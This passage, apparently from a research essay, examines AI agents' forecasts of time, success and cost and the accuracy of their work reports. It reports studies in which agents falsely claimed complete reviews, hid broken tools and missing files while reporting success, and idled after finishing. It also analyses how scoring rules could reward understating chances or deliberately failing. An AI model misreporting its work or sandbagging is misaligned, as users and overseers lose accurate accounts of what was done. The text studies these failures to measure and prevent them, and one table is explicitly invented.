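Agents sometimes forecast that they will work faster than people, though. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Claude Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol forecast about three times as long. On short tasks, neither forecast that it would be faster than a person. Perhaps agents start from a human duration and don't shorten it enough.

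Some of the overestimates also came after the work was finished. GPT-4o estimated that it had spent 42 seconds on tasks that took 8. An inflated estimate can pleasantly surprise users only if they hear it before the wait, so this error looks more like ignorance than strategy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents estimated the duration of finished work much more accurately when they could see clues such as timestamps. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with those clues and 5.4 without them.

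Ratings could still have influenced the forecasts, because neither study compared a model before and after training on user ratings. Such training could also strengthen a bias that began from ignorance. Some forecasts already overestimate how long work will take, and if users give higher ratings when work arrives early, training would reinforce those forecasts.

### Forecasts of success and cost

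An agent with a general habit of underpromising should also understate its chance of success. Most of the evidence points the other way.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them, and every model was overconfident. In a second experiment, they offered each model a series of contracts that paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. Even after several failures, every model predicted an average chance of success above 50%. Some, including several Claude models, learned to decline more contracts and so earned more.

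In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave agents 100 difficult software repairs. At several points, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
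| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

Claude's estimate of 17% is the only one below the actual success rate. A user who saw it and then received a working repair would be pleasantly surprised. But Claude's estimates fell at least as much during successful repairs as during failed ones, so a low estimate was of little use as a warning of failure.

Newer models also overestimate their success. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested agents on two sets of command-line tasks. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on the two sets, and the most overconfident, Qwen3.5-9B, by 38 and 41.

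Agents are also too optimistic about cost. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models inspect 500 software problems and forecast how many tokens they would use, which largely determines the bill. All eight tended to guess too low. Forecasting is difficult partly because token use is unpredictable. The most expensive of four attempts at the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

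Agents therefore tend to overestimate the time they need but underestimate the tokens they will use and the risk of failure. GPT-5 overestimated time in Garikaparthi's tests and underestimated tokens in Bai and colleagues' tests. If agents had learned that low expectations please people, we would expect them to be most cautious about predicting success, because users presumably care more about whether the work succeeds than about a few minutes.

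This evidence is still indirect, because the researchers asked for these forecasts in tests, and an agent might phrase a forecast differently for a customer. Training on ratings could also have lowered forecasts of success that were originally even higher.

### How a report can lower the standard

An agent's report can change the standard by which the user judges finished work, even though it is too late to change what the user predicted. Suppose an agent cuts a program's running time from 60 seconds to 45. It can report that the problem was unusually hard and that a simple fix would have saved only two seconds. Both statements may be true, but if a well-known method would have cut the time to 20 seconds, the user may be pleased with a poor result. In Cardozo's pen experiment, students liked a cheap pen more when they had just looked at other cheap pens, which suggests how this could work.

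To measure whether agents lower users' expectations, researchers could count how often agents' reports stress difficulty, and check whether agents compare their results with the best alternative or a weak one. They would also need an independent measure of how hard each task was, because a remark about difficulty can be useful information. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their own answers on 38 kinds of task. A model's reported effort often predicted its mistakes better than its stated confidence did, and was less overoptimistic. A remark that a task was hard therefore gives the user a reason to check the answer, even if it also works as an excuse.

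One result does look like underselling. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Claude Opus 5 usually scored its own finished programs too low, typically by more than 10 points out of 100. It gave itself 86 on two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. However, its programs averaged 96.8, which left little room to guess too high, so even an honest but uncertain estimate would usually have been too low. On one program that went badly wrong, Opus 5 and Sol both overestimated, guessing about 70 when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

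### Gaps and obstacles that agents leave out

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) examined whether agents had done the work they reported. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security flaws in a billing service, and recorded which files each agent read. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 attempts, even though seeing a single line counted as reading a file.

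In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed the review was complete. In another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in only about one in five did it admit it. The researchers designed the tasks to require long and careful reading, so these rates may be higher than on ordinary jobs.

Most agents didn't admit the gap, though doing so would have been an easy and honest way to lower the user's standard. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, but they didn't test this explanation. A person who sees only the final report may prefer one in which the agent claims to have covered everything, much as people in the refusal experiment preferred false answers to "I am unable to answer".

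Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed 58% of the faults that the researchers had planted, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%.

Agents also fail to report obstacles that make a task impossible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2026), which Smyth and colleagues cite, Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. They found that agents would conceal the problem and report success. OpenAI has trained a model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. But in Smyth and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

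Agents' failure to mention missing files doesn't show whether they also describe their work as harder than it was. A missing file is about the best excuse an agent could have, so leaving it out is the opposite of stressing difficulty to win leniency, but an agent could do both. Saying "This was a complex task" makes a modest result look better, whereas saying "I couldn't find the sales data" reveals that part of the job wasn't done.

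### An experiment to find the cause

The previous section suggested training two copies of a model on user ratings, one with its forecasts visible to users and one with them hidden. But today's models are overconfident, so a lower forecast after training may be a more honest one. To distinguish this from lowering users' expectations to get better ratings, researchers also need the model's best estimate of its success, before and after training.

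Researchers could ask for a model's forecast in a separate session, where the answer never reaches a user or affects a rating. As a second check, they could offer the model contracts like those used by Barkan and colleagues. If success pays $1 and failure costs $3, for example, accepting makes sense only when the chance of success is above 75%. This check is imperfect because a model may also decline a contract to avoid risk. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, one Claude model became much more selective about contracts while its stated chance of success fell only a little.

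The invented results below show what learned underpromising would look like.

| | Before training | After training, forecasts visible | After training, forecasts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| Private estimate | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Forecast given to users | 75% | 58% | 74% |

The copy with visible forecasts shows users 58% when its best estimate is 74%. This is underpromising because the forecast is below the model's own estimate, even though 58% is closer to the truth. If its private estimate had also fallen to 58%, ratings would have made the model more pessimistic, but it would not be underpromising.

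In an experiment on AI agents' forecasts, users should see the forecast before the work starts and rate the result after checking it. Otherwise the experiment would mostly test whether a forecast sounds good. The researchers should also record who leaves after seeing the forecast, and randomly raise or lower the forecast for some users to find out whether lower forecasts lead to better ratings. They would have to tell those users afterwards that they had altered the forecast.

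A version that tests time forecasts would also need to time the work itself, not just the delivery, because an agent could quote 30 minutes, finish in 10 and then wait. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, Astra finished and then deliberately paused in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify.

### Scoring forecasts for accuracy

Developers could discourage underpromising by rewarding accurate forecasts. Suppose an agent forecasts a chance of success f, and the developer deducts the squared error, which is (1 − f)² if the task succeeds and f² if it fails. If the real chance is p, the average deduction is

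p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecast affects only the right-hand term, which is smallest when f equals p. An agent with an 80% chance of success loses 0.16 on average if it forecasts 80%, and 0.25 if it forecasts 50%. If the agent is rewarded only for accuracy, understating its chance of success lowers its average reward.

If users also give higher ratings when the forecast is low, the agent's net gain from understating depends on how heavily the developer weights accuracy. Suppose each 10 points of understatement earns the agent an extra 0.02 from pleased users. The last two columns show its net gain over an honest forecast of 80%, first with accuracy at normal weight and then at five times that weight.

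| Forecast | Gain from ratings | Loss in accuracy | Net gain, normal weight | Net gain, five times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.39 |

At normal weight, the agent still does best by understating its chances by 10 points, because the squared error is very small near the truth. At five times the weight, the best understatement is 2 points. To remove the gain from understating completely, the developer has to stop ratings from rewarding the forecast, for example by training the forecast only on accuracy and using the ratings only to train the work that follows.

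A very heavy weight on accuracy also gives an agent a reason to fail on purpose, because it can get a perfect accuracy score by forecasting certain failure and then failing. If success earns 1 point and accuracy has weight w, an honest attempt with probability p of success earns p − w·p(1 − p) on average, while deliberate failure earns 0. The attempt is worth more only if p is above 1 − 1/w. With w at 5, the agent would do better to fail deliberately at any task where its chance of success is below 80%.

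In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) first recorded how well a model did in five attempts at each problem. They then trained it to say, before answering, whether it would solve the problem itself or pass it to a stronger model, and rewarded choices that matched the record. Failing on purpose couldn't increase the model's reward, because the record was already complete. The models' choices generally became more accurate, and their average scores on math and science didn't fall. When the researchers instead trained models to copy the correct choices, average math performance fell to about a third of its original level.

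That reward was for a yes-or-no choice, so it wouldn't teach a model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% one. A developer could instead compare the model's percentage forecasts with the share of recorded attempts that succeeded, and record new attempts whenever the model's abilities change. For a long task, the forecast should cover the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence as the chance that the task eventually succeeds, because several next steps can lead to success.

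For time forecasts, as with quoted waits, the best margin depends on how much worse it is to finish late than early. If the developer penalizes each minute of underestimation nine times as heavily as each minute of overestimation, the agent scores best by forecasting a time it will meet in 90% of cases. It can tell the user, "Nine out of ten jobs like this finish within 25 minutes." Most users will get their work early, without the agent understating how fast it works.
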